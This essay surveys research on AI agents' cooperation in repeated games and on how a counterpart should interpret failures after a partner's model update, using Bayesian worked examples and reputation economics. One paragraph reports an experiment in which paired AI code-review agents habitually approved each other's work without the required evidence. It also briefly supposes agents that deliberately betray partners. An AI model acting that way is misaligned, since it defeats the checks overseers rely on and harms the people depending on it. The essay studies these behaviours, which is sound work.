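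The researchers used these programs to simulate natural selection among 12 players, four with each attitude. Every player met every other player in a 1,000-round match. The simulation then copied one player, with high scorers more likely to be chosen, and removed another at random. It repeated this until all 12 had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference, each attitude would win a third of the runs.

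In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran the same test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Gemini models. These are the results for the two lineages with the plainest of three prompt styles:

| Model | Aggressive wins | Cooperative wins | Neutral wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 49% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 53% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 53% | 45% |

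The cooperative attitude was the most frequent winner in 10 of the 12 combinations of four new models and three prompt styles. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that cooperative bias persists across model generations without substantial change.

The second conclusion holds less well when aggressive players start with eight of the 12 places. In those runs, they won 36 per cent of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies and 12 per cent with Sonnet 4.6's. With OpenAI's models, their share of wins fell from 66 per cent with ChatGPT-4o to 22 per cent with GPT-5.4 Mini.

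A model whose aggressive strategies win less often is not necessarily a better partner. Against cooperative strategies, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated 26 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 Mini's only 2.5 per cent. The cooperative strategies retaliated, so the newer model's aggressive strategies scored poorly and spread less. But a cooperative player who met one would also have scored less, 1.07 points a round instead of 1.55.

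Both studies also tested noise, a 10 per cent chance that a player makes the opposite move by mistake. Noise helped the aggressive attitude in all 12 of the new combinations when each attitude started with four players. Willis and colleagues think aggressive players benefit because a defection no longer proves that the partner meant to exploit anyone. On average, noise cut the share of cooperative wins by 13 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 6 for Sonnet 4.6. For OpenAI's models, the reduction grew from 6 points with ChatGPT-4o to 15 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The earlier study probably ran only 100 simulations per condition, and Zúñiga Bolívar calculates that the smaller reduction in the newer Claude model could be due to chance. The larger reduction in the newer OpenAI model could also be due to chance.

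The comparison between generations has other weaknesses. In the newer study, each provider's own model turned its strategies into programs, so a difference between generations could come from the programming rather than the strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar also generated only one set of strategies for each model and prompt style, and another set might have done better or worse.

Both research projects found that Anthropic's models changed little on average, though they covered different updates. Gemini 2.5 Flash was fairly uncooperative in both. It cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, and in the simulations its aggressive strategies won up to 77 per cent of runs when they started in the majority and moves could flip.

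The two studies tested different OpenAI models on very different tasks, so their results may not conflict, even though they seem to. OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative in Affonso's games, while GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest share of cooperative wins in the replication. GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral strategies, which cooperated with each other in 88 per cent of rounds, were plans for a long relationship, whereas Affonso asked for single moves in a short game with a known end. A model could easily cooperate in one of these tasks and defect in the other.

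Affonso and Zúñiga Bolívar both describe the provider as the best predictor of cooperation, but this claim is weaker than it sounds. In Affonso's data, the provider accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation among the 25 models, but randomly sorting the same models into seven groups of the same sizes as the providers' groups would account for about 25 per cent on average. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that the two Gemini models sometimes differ more from each other than from other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and neither study shows how those would behave.

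### What a change of model costs both sides

Suppose the purchasing agent plays tit-for-tat against a sales agent that runs on GPT-4o Mini for 100 rounds, then on GPT-5 Mini. The payoffs are standard, and neither side knows when the relationship will end. As a first approximation, the sales agent cooperates at random, whatever the purchasing agent does, at Affonso's average rates of 50.3 per cent before the change and 6.3 per cent after it.

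Under tit-for-tat, the purchaser ends up cooperating as often as the supplier, one round later. If the supplier cooperates with probability p, each side averages

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²

points a round. The first term is for rounds in which both cooperate, the second for rounds in which only the other side does, and the third for rounds in which both defect. This gives each side 2.26 points a round before the change and 1.19 after it.

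The exception is round 101, when the purchaser is still copying the old model's last move. In that round the supplier averages 2.92 points and the purchaser 0.72. The supplier gains about two thirds of a point once, then loses more than a point in every later round, so this would be a very bad plan for a deliberate betrayal. It would benefit the supplier only against a purchaser who never retaliated. In that case the supplier's score would rise from 3.99 to 4.87 points a round, and the purchaser's would fall from 1.51 to 0.19.

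A more realistic version lets the supplier react to the purchaser. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 67.2 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 18.3 per cent after its partner had defected. For GPT-5 Mini the figures are 10.5 and 2.8 per cent. Against tit-for-tat, the purchaser's last move is the supplier's own move from two rounds earlier. The supplier's long-run rate of cooperation, q, must therefore satisfy

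q = r_C q + r_D (1 − q)

where r_C and r_D are its rates after cooperation and after defection. The solution is 35.8 per cent for GPT-4o Mini and 3.0 per cent for GPT-5 Mini.

| Assumption about the supplier | Before, each side | After, each side |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the purchaser's moves | 2.26 | 1.19 |
| Reacts to the purchaser's last move | 1.95 | 1.09 |

The loss is large either way, but the exact figures are rough because they come from applying averages from ten different short games to one long one. The same formula predicts that even Claude Opus 4.6 would eventually cooperate only 38 per cent of the time against tit-for-tat. It rarely defects first, but it forgives only 4.5 per cent of defections, so one lapse can start a long run of retaliation. Ten-round games can't show whether this would happen over hundreds of rounds.

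Replacing one agent can also harm a whole group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units a round to a shared pool. If the pool held less than 120 units after ten rounds, everyone risked losing their remaining units. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed 2 units each per round and reached the target every time. When Qwen3-235B replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could still reach the target with Qwen as a member, because they tended to contribute slightly more than their share.

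### How far a prompt can override the model

Affonso's figures describe how models behave without instructions on how to treat a partner. A deployed agent usually has instructions, and these can matter as much as the model. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for a game in which players can pay into a fund that benefits everyone. GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies cooperated 67 per cent of the time when it was told to be "altruistic", "prosocial" or similar, and 9 per cent when it was told to be "selfish", "opportunistic" or similar. The 58-point gap is larger than the fall from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the instructions about as strongly (68 and 8 per cent), but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite responded much less (39 and 14 per cent).

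Even the layout of an instruction can greatly affect how often a model cooperates. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, presenting the same instruction as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats, while the same change in format moved another model's rate by only 1 point. An operator who reformats a system prompt could therefore unintentionally change an agent's behaviour more than most updates would.

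The size of the stakes also affects cooperation. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play 10,000 prisoner's dilemmas in which the payoffs were penalties. Multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the best move unchanged, but it raised cooperation in some models and lowered it in others. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". For Claude and Gemini, this reversed at higher stakes. So an instruction that an operator tested on small orders might have the opposite effect on large ones.

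An instruction that works on one model may also fail on its replacement. In one version of their game, Huynh and colleagues set the risk of loss to zero, so that paying into the pool was a waste. Claude Haiku 4.5 still paid in 20.9 of its 40 units, and Grok 4.20 paid in 37.4. Neutral wording made little difference to either. When the researchers then added an instruction that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered, Haiku's payment fell to 0.3 units, but Grok's was still 36.7.

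## What a counterpart does, and should infer, when a reliable partner starts to fail

The purchasing agent doesn't know which model the sales agent runs on, so figures on how often each model version cooperates can't help it much. It must decide about the next order based on eight months of good orders and two broken promises in one week. A few experiments have measured what AI agents do in a similar position, and probability theory can largely determine what they should conclude.

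### Paying to check a teammate

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Yujiao Chen, 2026) measured trust by how much an agent pays to check another agent's work. Four agents must give a four-part password to escape a room. Each can solve one part. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. The right password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins as their score, so an agent can save coins by trusting a teammate's answer, but it may die if that answer is wrong.

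Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script, so Chen could choose the games in which it would be wrong. The others aren't told about D's mistakes and have to infer them when two agents endorse conflicting answers to D's puzzle, or when a volunteer dies.

Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version that reasons normally within a game but carries nothing over to the next. If a model checks less than its memoryless version, the difference comes from what it remembers about its teammates. In the table, the first three columns of figures are checks per game, and the last two are the percentage of checks aimed at D.

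| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only | Aimed at D, no memory | Aimed at D, after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

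With a reliable teammate, the four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. GPT-5.4 Mini cut it less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut it at all. The purchasing agent had done something similar when it stopped asking for rival quotes.

A failure in the first game comes before D has any record, so it prevents trust from forming. To test what happens once trust has formed, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then fail twice. Opus's checks rose from 1.3 to 2.5 per game and Sonnet's from 2.2 to 2.9, both still well below their memoryless versions. These averages include the three games before the failures, so the actual rise was probably steeper. Checking fell again as D resumed answering correctly, but more slowly than it had at first, and for most models it didn't return to its earlier low within the 11 games.

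The models also differed in which agents they checked after a single failure. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D, whereas Opus and Sonnet, according to Chen, rechecked the whole team, including agents that had never been wrong. The figures support this for Opus. Sonnet checked more only when D's failure came later in the games; after an early failure, it checked no more than when D was always right. When D failed in the first two games, both Claude models aimed more than half of their checks at it.

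### Failures that come together

Chen kept the number of failures at two and varied their timing, a comparison that bears directly on updates. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet afterwards aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the figure was 24 per cent, about the same as after a single failure. For Opus the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. Two adjacent failures therefore left more suspicion than two spread apart, even though the spread-out pair included the more recent failure.

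A model update tends to cause failures that come close together. The sales agent's two broken promises had a single cause, and other habits that depended on the old model would fail in the same week. Chen mentions "a bad deploy" as one source of such bursts and warns that the extra checking they prompt may continue after the fault is gone.

An update also comes after a good record, and the models differed in how they treated failures that followed one. When the two adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27 per cent of its checks at D over the whole run, less than after the spread-out failures. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39 per cent of its checks at D if it had failed in mid-run, against 55 per cent if it had failed at the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked D more after mid-run failures than after early ones (92 against 82 per cent for GPT-5.1, and 43 against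 21 for Gemini). So a long record might protect the sales agent if the purchasing agent runs on Opus, and count against it if the purchasing agent runs on GPT-5.1. Each of these schedules had only ten runs per model, and D was a script that never reacted to anything, so the differences between models are suggestive at best.

Chen points out that an agent that only counted failures would treat both pairs alike, and suggests that the models remember a partner as a short story, in which two failures in a row add up to "D is unreliable". But an agent that allows for change should also take consecutive failures more seriously, because they suggest that something happened, while the same number scattered over a long record looks like a constant low error rate.

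### Retaliation, forgiveness and replaced partners

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested retaliation directly. Two agents running on Gemini Pro chose how much of a product to make, and the price fell as their total output rose. An agent that made x units while the other made y earned

x(15 − x − y)

By round 5 both agents had settled on 3.75 units, which gives the highest joint profit, with each earning 28.1. In round 6 the researchers made one agent produce 5.625, the most profitable reply to a partner that makes 3.75. The other agent raised its output to 5. In round 7 the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5, and the other went straight back to 3.75.

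Yao and colleagues read this as punishment followed by forgiveness, but the punisher gave up almost no profit. When its partner makes 5.625 units, an agent earns 21.1 by staying at 3.75, 21.9 by making 5, and at most 22.0, so self-interest alone would have led to nearly the same move. The offender also had to earn its forgiveness by making only 2.5 units, which lowered its own profit and raised its partner's to 32.8. An updated sales agent would be unlikely to make such a concession, since it doesn't know that it has broken a habit. This was also one illustrative run, and the prompt that the paper prints for its other game told agents to punish exploitation.

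In these tests, a script or the researchers caused the failures, and the partner stayed the same. Some studies replaced the partner instead. In *TeamTR* (2026), researchers trained three small models as a team, then replaced the smallest with a newer, larger one. The team's score on a mathematics test immediately dropped by 18 per cent, then recovered gradually with more training. Aligning the new model with the team on 500 sample situations beforehand removed most of the drop. So even an upgrade can look like a failure to partners that had adapted to the old model.

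Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, switched an opponent from one fixed strategy to another in the middle of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, without notice. AI players needed 3.7 rounds on average to recover, and ten human volunteers needed 5.4. (The paper's introduction claims the reverse, that people adapted faster, so the comparison with humans is hard to rely on.)

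Only one experiment seems to have varied whether an agent was told that its partner had been replaced. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents reviewed each other's code and got into the habit of approving it without the evidence their rules required. Cahyono then replaced one partner with an agent that had no memory but used the same name. The remaining agent approved unverified work 73 per cent of the time whether or not it had received a notice about the replacement, and it never mentioned the change in the reasons it gave for its verdicts. This suggests that an agent can read a notice and carry on as before. But the new agent ran on the same model as the old one, and the experiment measured a bad habit, which may persist for different reasons than trust does.

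No published experiment appears to have replaced a partner's model mid-game, told only some counterparts about the change, and compared their reactions. We therefore don't know how AI agents respond to an update notice, but we can work out how they should respond.

### Three explanations for six defections

Suppose a supplier has cooperated in 190 of 200 rounds, or 95 per cent, and then defects in six of the next ten. The purchaser considers three explanations and gives each a prior, the probability it would have assigned before seeing those ten rounds:

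- **No change (0.93).** The supplier still defects 5 per cent of the time and has had a run of bad luck.
- **Replaced policy (0.05).** An update has given the supplier a new rule for choosing its actions. The purchaser knows nothing about the new rule, so every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.
- **Deliberate turn (0.02).** The supplier has decided to exploit the purchaser and now defects 90 per cent of the time.

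The priors are invented, but the one for an update is not unreasonably high. OpenAI updated the model behind chat-latest four times in about six months. If a round takes a day, roughly one ten-round stretch in five would contain an update at that rate, though many updates would not affect cooperation. Nobody has measured how often agents turn against their partners.

The next step is to ask how probable six defections in ten would be under each explanation. If the supplier defects with probability d, the answer is

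210 × d⁶ × (1 − d)⁴

where 210 is the number of ways to arrange six defections among ten rounds. With d = 0.05 this is 0.0000027, or about one in 374,000. With d = 0.9 it is 0.011. For a replaced policy, the purchaser has to average the formula over all values of d from 0 to 1, which gives exactly 1/11, or 0.091. (If every rate is equally likely, so is every number of defections from zero to ten, and there are 11 of them.)

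We multiply each prior by this probability, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100 per cent. Each result is a posterior, the probability after seeing the evidence.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of six defections | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.93 | 0.0000027 | 0.0000025 | 0.05% |
| Replaced policy | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.0045 | 95.3% |
| Deliberate turn | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.00022 | 4.7% |

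The purchaser should be almost certain that something has changed and put the chance of a deliberate turn at about 5 per cent.

Now suppose it had never thought of an update. The middle row disappears, and the other two products have to share the whole 100 per cent. A deliberate turn gets 0.00022 out of 0.0002225, or about 99 per cent. Leaving one explanation off the list has turned a 5 per cent suspicion into near certainty. (The 99 per cent treats the old 5 per cent defection rate as exact. If the purchaser allows for having estimated it from 200 rounds, the figure is 95 per cent, which is hardly more comforting for the supplier.)

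The reassuring 5 per cent is also fragile. It depends on assuming that a traitor would defect nine times in ten, whereas this supplier defected only six times. With eight defections, the probability of a deliberate turn would have been 46 per cent, and with nine, 63 per cent. A clever traitor could also defect at whatever rate benefited it most, cooperating now and then to keep the purchaser from leaving.

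If the purchaser doesn't know a traitor's rate either, the deliberate turn gets the same flat range of rates as the replaced policy, and therefore the same 1/11. The evidence still rules out bad luck, but the odds of an update against a betrayal stay at their starting value of 0.05 to 0.02, or 5 to 2, which makes a betrayal 29 per cent likely. A hundred more rounds wouldn't help, because any pattern would be as likely under one explanation as under the other. To tell them apart, the purchaser needs another kind of evidence, such as when the provider released a new model or whether other customers saw the same change on the same day.

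If the purchaser starts by treating every rate of cooperation as equally likely, and the supplier then cooperates in four of ten rounds, the expected rate for the next round is (4 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 42 per cent, whichever of the two explanations is right. The purchaser can therefore judge fairly well how far to rely on the supplier's next promise, even if it has little idea why the last ones failed.

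### What an update notice adds

One source of such evidence is an update notice, a message telling counterparts that an agent has changed. A traitor might also send one, so the purchaser should multiply the odds of 5 to 2 by the probability that an updated supplier would send the notice, divided by the probability that a traitor would.

| Updated supplier sends it | Traitor sends it | Odds, update to betrayal | Probability of betrayal |
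|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 80% | 20% | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 5 to 2 | 29% |
| 50% | 95% | 1.3 to 1 | 43% |

The notice in the top row nearly settles the question, because the purchaser can verify it and a traitor can hardly ever fake it. A notice that traitors and honest suppliers are equally likely to send is no evidence either way. If traitors are more likely to send it, perhaps because honest operators often don't bother, "we've just had an update" becomes a reason for suspicion.

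Verification can establish that the model changed on a certain night, but an operator can also change models on purpose to get a harder bargainer, or carry out a real update as cover. The 20 per cent in the second row allows for that. If reliable notices were common, a missing one would also be evidence of betrayal. If 80 per cent of updated suppliers sent one and only 2 per cent of traitors could, a supplier that changed without a notice would have a 66 per cent chance of being a traitor. While hardly any operators send notices, a missing notice is almost no evidence.

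Experiments with people show a similar difference between verified and unverified explanations. In *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), volunteers played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer reversed one move in eight. Some players saw only the resulting moves. Others also saw what their partner had meant to do, which the partner could not fake. This information raised cooperation from 32 to 60 per cent when cooperating gave the partner 1.5 times what it cost, and from 59 to 75 per cent when it gave four times the cost. When a partner's intention and move differed, players followed the intention 82 per cent of the time.

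*Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) used the same error rate but let players state their own intentions, truthfully or not. When the benefit of cooperating was twice its cost, these messages raised first-round cooperation from 47 to 60 per cent. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, they lowered it from 39 to 28 per cent. The published version, *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg, 2017), notes that most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. Both this study and the one with verified intentions used the 1.5 payoffs, so their overall results can be compared. Verified intentions nearly doubled cooperation, while unverified claims left it slightly lower, at 21 per cent instead of 25.

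Unlike these accidents, an update may change how the partner behaves from then on. When a computer reverses a single move, the partner's character stays the same, so the old record remains a good guide and forgiveness is easy to justify. A notice that the sales agent has a new model gives the purchaser reason to excuse the broken quote, but also to doubt whether eight months of evidence still applies. The notice is most useful before the first failure. If the purchasing agent had received one on Monday night, it could have made Thursday's order smaller.

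### Apologies from AI agents

The purchasing agent could also ask the sales agent to explain itself. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents that apologise then cooperate. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each send an apology of up to 30 words, and then asked both for their next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking over some of the partner's penalty points. The table covers cases where the apologising agent had defected against a cooperative partner. The first two columns of figures come from the experiment without compensation.

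| Model | Cooperated after apologising | Partner cooperated | Offered compensation | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Claude's apologies helped somewhat in predicting whether it would cooperate, because it did so only 41 per cent of the time when it didn't apologise. After both sides had defected, Mistral was less likely to cooperate when it apologised (49 per cent of cases) than when it didn't (94 per cent). The models' stated reasons were no better a guide. After defecting, Claude and Mistral could both choose "repair trust" as their reason for apologising, but in the version with some memory of earlier play, this led to mutual cooperation 74 per cent of the time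 with Claude and 23 per cent with Mistral.

For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, mutual cooperation followed compensation every time. For Claude, it was less common after compensation (3 of 14 cases) than after a plain apology (9 of 16), although compensation might seem more convincing than words because it requires giving something up. Ufeoshi and colleagues stress that the models chose when to apologise and when to compensate, so these results don't show what an apology causes.

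An apology is hard for a counterpart to interpret because its meaning depends on the model behind it, which may have changed. Even if the purchasing agent had learned over eight months that the sales agent's apologies were reliable, it would have learned this about the old model. A refund for the missing boxes is still worth having, because it repairs part of the harm whether or not it predicts how the sales agent will behave.

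### The responses open to a counterpart

The purchasing agent can lower the stakes by ordering 400 boxes instead of 4,000. It learns nearly as much about whether the supplier now keeps its word, at a tenth of the risk. If the supplier in the worked example honoured five small orders in a row, its expected rate of cooperation would rise from 42 to 59 per cent, again without the purchaser having to judge its motives. But a supplier may treat small and large orders differently. A traitor could honour small orders to win back a large one, and an honest model may respond to the size of the stakes, as some models did in the penalty games of Han and colleagues. The purchaser should therefore increase its orders in steps.

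**Fresh checks.** A check is worth paying for when it costs less than the probability of a failure times the loss the check would prevent. Suppose a short delivery costs the mail-order company $500, and a call to the warehouse would always reveal the shortage in time. That call was worth up to $25 when the supplier failed 5 per cent of the time, and it is worth up to $292 at a failure rate of 58 per cent. The purchaser needs to apply this test to every one of the supplier's habits it had stopped checking, since an update that broke one may have broken others. Other suppliers might run on the same provider's model, so the purchaser may have reason to recheck them even if they have done nothing wrong, as Opus did with its teammates.

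Checking everything indefinitely doesn't solve the problem, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest in all six of Chen's scenarios. Ninety-nine per cent of its agents' deaths happened because nobody had volunteered a password, and hardly any because an agent had trusted a wrong answer. The game penalises delay by design, but a purchaser that ran out of boxes while verifying its suppliers would have much the same problem.

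**One forgiven defection.** If both sides play tit-for-tat and the supplier slips once, forgiving the slip prevents a cycle of retaliation and so saves the purchaser half a point in each remaining round. If the supplier has in fact become a constant defector, forgiving it once costs the purchaser one point, since it scores 0 in the next round instead of 1. With n rounds left and a probability q that it was only a slip, forgiveness pays when

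q × n/2 > 1 − q, or q > 2/(n + 2)

With 20 rounds left, trusting the partner again is worthwhile if the chance of an innocent slip is at least 9 per cent, but with two rounds left that threshold rises to 50 per cent. The threshold also rises with the stakes. If trusting a traitor once more would lose 50 points instead of one, it is 83 per cent with 20 rounds left. The purchasing agent risked little by overlooking a raised quote on Tuesday, but would have risked much more by placing another order for 4,000 boxes after Thursday.

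In simulations, forgiveness becomes more valuable as mistakes become more common. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compared limited retaliation with a rule that never forgives, and found that the advantage of limited retaliation grew as the error rate rose from 2 to 10 to 30 per cent. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found, however, that others can exploit forgiveness when cooperation is worth little, and that forgiveness fails in a population that exploiters already dominate.

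These results concern occasional mistakes, but an update may replace the rule the partner follows. Forgiveness then helps only if the new policy responds to it, and some model versions defect most of the time whatever their partner does. Six defections in ten rounds are far too many for the purchaser to treat as occasional mistakes.

The purchaser can ask the packaging firm whether its agent's model has changed, since the firm can look up which model the agent uses and read the logs. A dishonest firm could lie, so the purchaser learns more from details it can check, such as a release date. Asking is also the only response that could lead to a repair. If the firm is honest and hasn't noticed the problem, somebody there might see how the new model interprets "keep quotes current" and correct the instruction the same afternoon.

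### The case against leniency

The mail-order company is short of 1,500 boxes whether the packaging firm cheated it or changed models. The expected rate of cooperation is 42 per cent in either case, so a purchaser that kept placing large orders out of sympathy would lose as much, on average, as one whose supplier was cheating it.

Leniency can also weaken the incentive to avoid the harm. An operator that knows its customers will excuse anything that follows an update has less reason to test whether the new model keeps existing promises before switching to it, and a dishonest operator can use the update as an excuse. Arechar and colleagues argue that when players can't observe intentions, a strategy based on reciprocity must sometimes punish accidental defections, or others would have no incentive to cooperate. In Rand's experiment, when cooperation paid least, about 15 per cent of participants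 used a strategy that counted accidental defections against a partner even though they could see that the partner had meant well.

These are good arguments for limiting exposure to the supplier, whatever the cause of its failures. They are weaker as arguments for retaliation or for ending the relationship. Punishment deters only if someone at the packaging firm notices it and connects it with the update, and if a customer leaves without explanation, the firm could easily put the lost orders down to a slow month. If the change was accidental, the firm can reverse it in an afternoon once it learns of it and would then be as good a supplier as before, whereas a firm that meant to cheat will look for another way. The purchasing agent can limit its exposure and still give the firm a chance to fix the problem by ordering a few days' boxes, getting a rival quote for the rest, and telling the firm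 which two promises its agent broke and when.

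## Economic models of reputation when the holder of a name can change

How customers react to an update affects how much care an operator takes over the next one. Economists have studied a similar problem in shops and firms, which can keep a name while the people behind it change. In their models, a reputation is what customers believe about the current holder of a name, based on past results. The holder works hard only if good results will improve that belief and bring in money later. This incentive disappears once customers have made up their minds, but the possibility that the holder has changed can stop them from doing so permanently.

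### Fixed and changing ability

Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, described a manager whose employers can't see how hard the manager works. Output in period t is

y_t = η_t + a_t + ε_t

where η is ability, a is effort and ε is luck. Nobody knows the manager's ability, not even the manager. Employers estimate it from past output and pay in advance for what they expect to get. Extra effort raises output, which looks like ability and leads to higher pay later. Employers aren't fooled, because they know how much effort to expect and subtract it. But a manager who did less than expected would look less able, so the effort continues.

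If ability is fixed, this incentive fades. The record grows, each new result counts for less, and effort falls towards zero. If ability drifts at random, old results go out of date and the latest one always keeps some weight. In the long run, an extra dollar of output then earns the manager future pay worth

β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ)

dollars. Here β is today's value of a dollar paid next period, and μ is the weight that employers leave on their old estimate when a new result comes in. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems*, corrected some of the mathematics and found that the conclusions still hold. The table uses a β of 0.99.

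| Typical drift in ability per period, compared with luck | Weight on the latest result | Future pay per extra dollar of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls to 0% | Falls to $0 |
| 1% | 1% | $0.50 |
| 10% | 9.5% | $0.90 |
| 100% | 62% | $0.98 |

Even a very small drift restores half of the incentive. Among AI agents, the closest match is one that learns continually.

### How a false reputation wears out

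A firm may also have an undeserved reputation for honesty. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a firm that serves a new customer in each round. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff.

| | Customer relies on the firm | Customer takes precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes an effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

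The firm always gains one point by cutting corners, and a customer will rely on it only if it seems more likely than not to make an effort. Customers can't see the effort, only the current and earlier results, which depend partly on luck. They think the firm may be an honest type that always makes an effort. An ordinary firm, which cares only about its income, can profit by imitating that type, and if it is patient enough, it will average close to two points a round.

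Cripps and colleagues proved that the imitation can't last. Once customers are nearly sure of the firm, one bad result hardly changes their opinion, so an occasional lapse does the firm almost no harm. But the lapses add up, and customers eventually learn from the results that the firm is ordinary. The proof assumes that any result can follow either effort or a lapse, and that customers could tell the two apart if they saw enough results. If customers could see the effort itself, the first lapse would expose the firm, and fear of exposure could keep it working indefinitely.

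The theorem shows that a long record can reduce a firm's reason to add to it. It doesn't establish how long the false reputation lasts, so we can't use it to judge whether the packaging firm's eight good months are many or few. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a theory of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty.

### Replacements that customers can't see

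In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) give the example of a disappointing meal at a familiar restaurant. A regular customer may conclude that "perhaps something has changed" rather than that all the earlier meals were lucky. Their survey sets out a theory they first published in 2001, in which this suspicion helps the restaurant.

A firm is either competent, in which case it can choose to make a costly effort, or inept, in which case it never does. Effort produces a good result with probability ρ_H and no effort with the lower probability ρ_L. After each round the firm survives with probability λ. Otherwise a new holder takes over the name, unseen by customers, and is competent with probability m₀. If customers put the chance of a competent holder at m and expect such a holder to make an effort, a good result changes their belief to

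λ × ρ_H m / (ρ_H m + ρ_L(1 − m)) + (1 − λ) × m₀

The fraction is the usual update on the evidence. The last term allows for the possibility that the holder has been replaced since then, so customers never become certain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good result is worth $100 to the customer, who pays the expected value. A firm produces a good result 90 per cent of the time if it makes an effort and 50 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If the firm cannot be replaced and customers are already 99.9 per cent sure that it is competent, the next price will be $89.98 after a good result and $89.80 after a bad one, a difference of 18 cents. Now suppose that a new holder takes over the name in 5 per cent of rounds and is competent half the time. However good the record, customers are never more than 94.6 per cent sure that the current holder is competent. At that level, the next price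 is $7.32 lower after a bad result than after a good one.

If effort costs c and δ measures the firm's patience, effort is worthwhile whenever this difference in price is at least

c / (δλ(ρ_H − ρ_L))

at every belief customers could hold. Replacements keep the difference from shrinking to nothing, so a competent firm will go on making an effort if c is small enough. Without them, effort can collapse altogether. Customers foresee that a trusted firm will stop trying, so they won't pay extra for a good record, which removes the reason to build one. This result depends on customers reacting only to their current belief about the firm. If they could all agree to punish a bad result for a while, they could keep the firm working without any replacements.

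Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, added replacements that customers can't see to the theory of honest and ordinary firms. If one firm in a thousand is replaced each round, and a tenth of new holders are honest, customers can never put the chance of an honest holder below one in ten thousand. A patient enough firm can always rebuild its reputation from even that small chance. As replacements become rarer and firms more patient, an ordinary firm's guaranteed average approaches the full 2 points. For this to hold at every point in the firm's history, including after a terrible run of results, patience has to grow fast enough as replacements become rarer.

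### Old names for sale and new names for free

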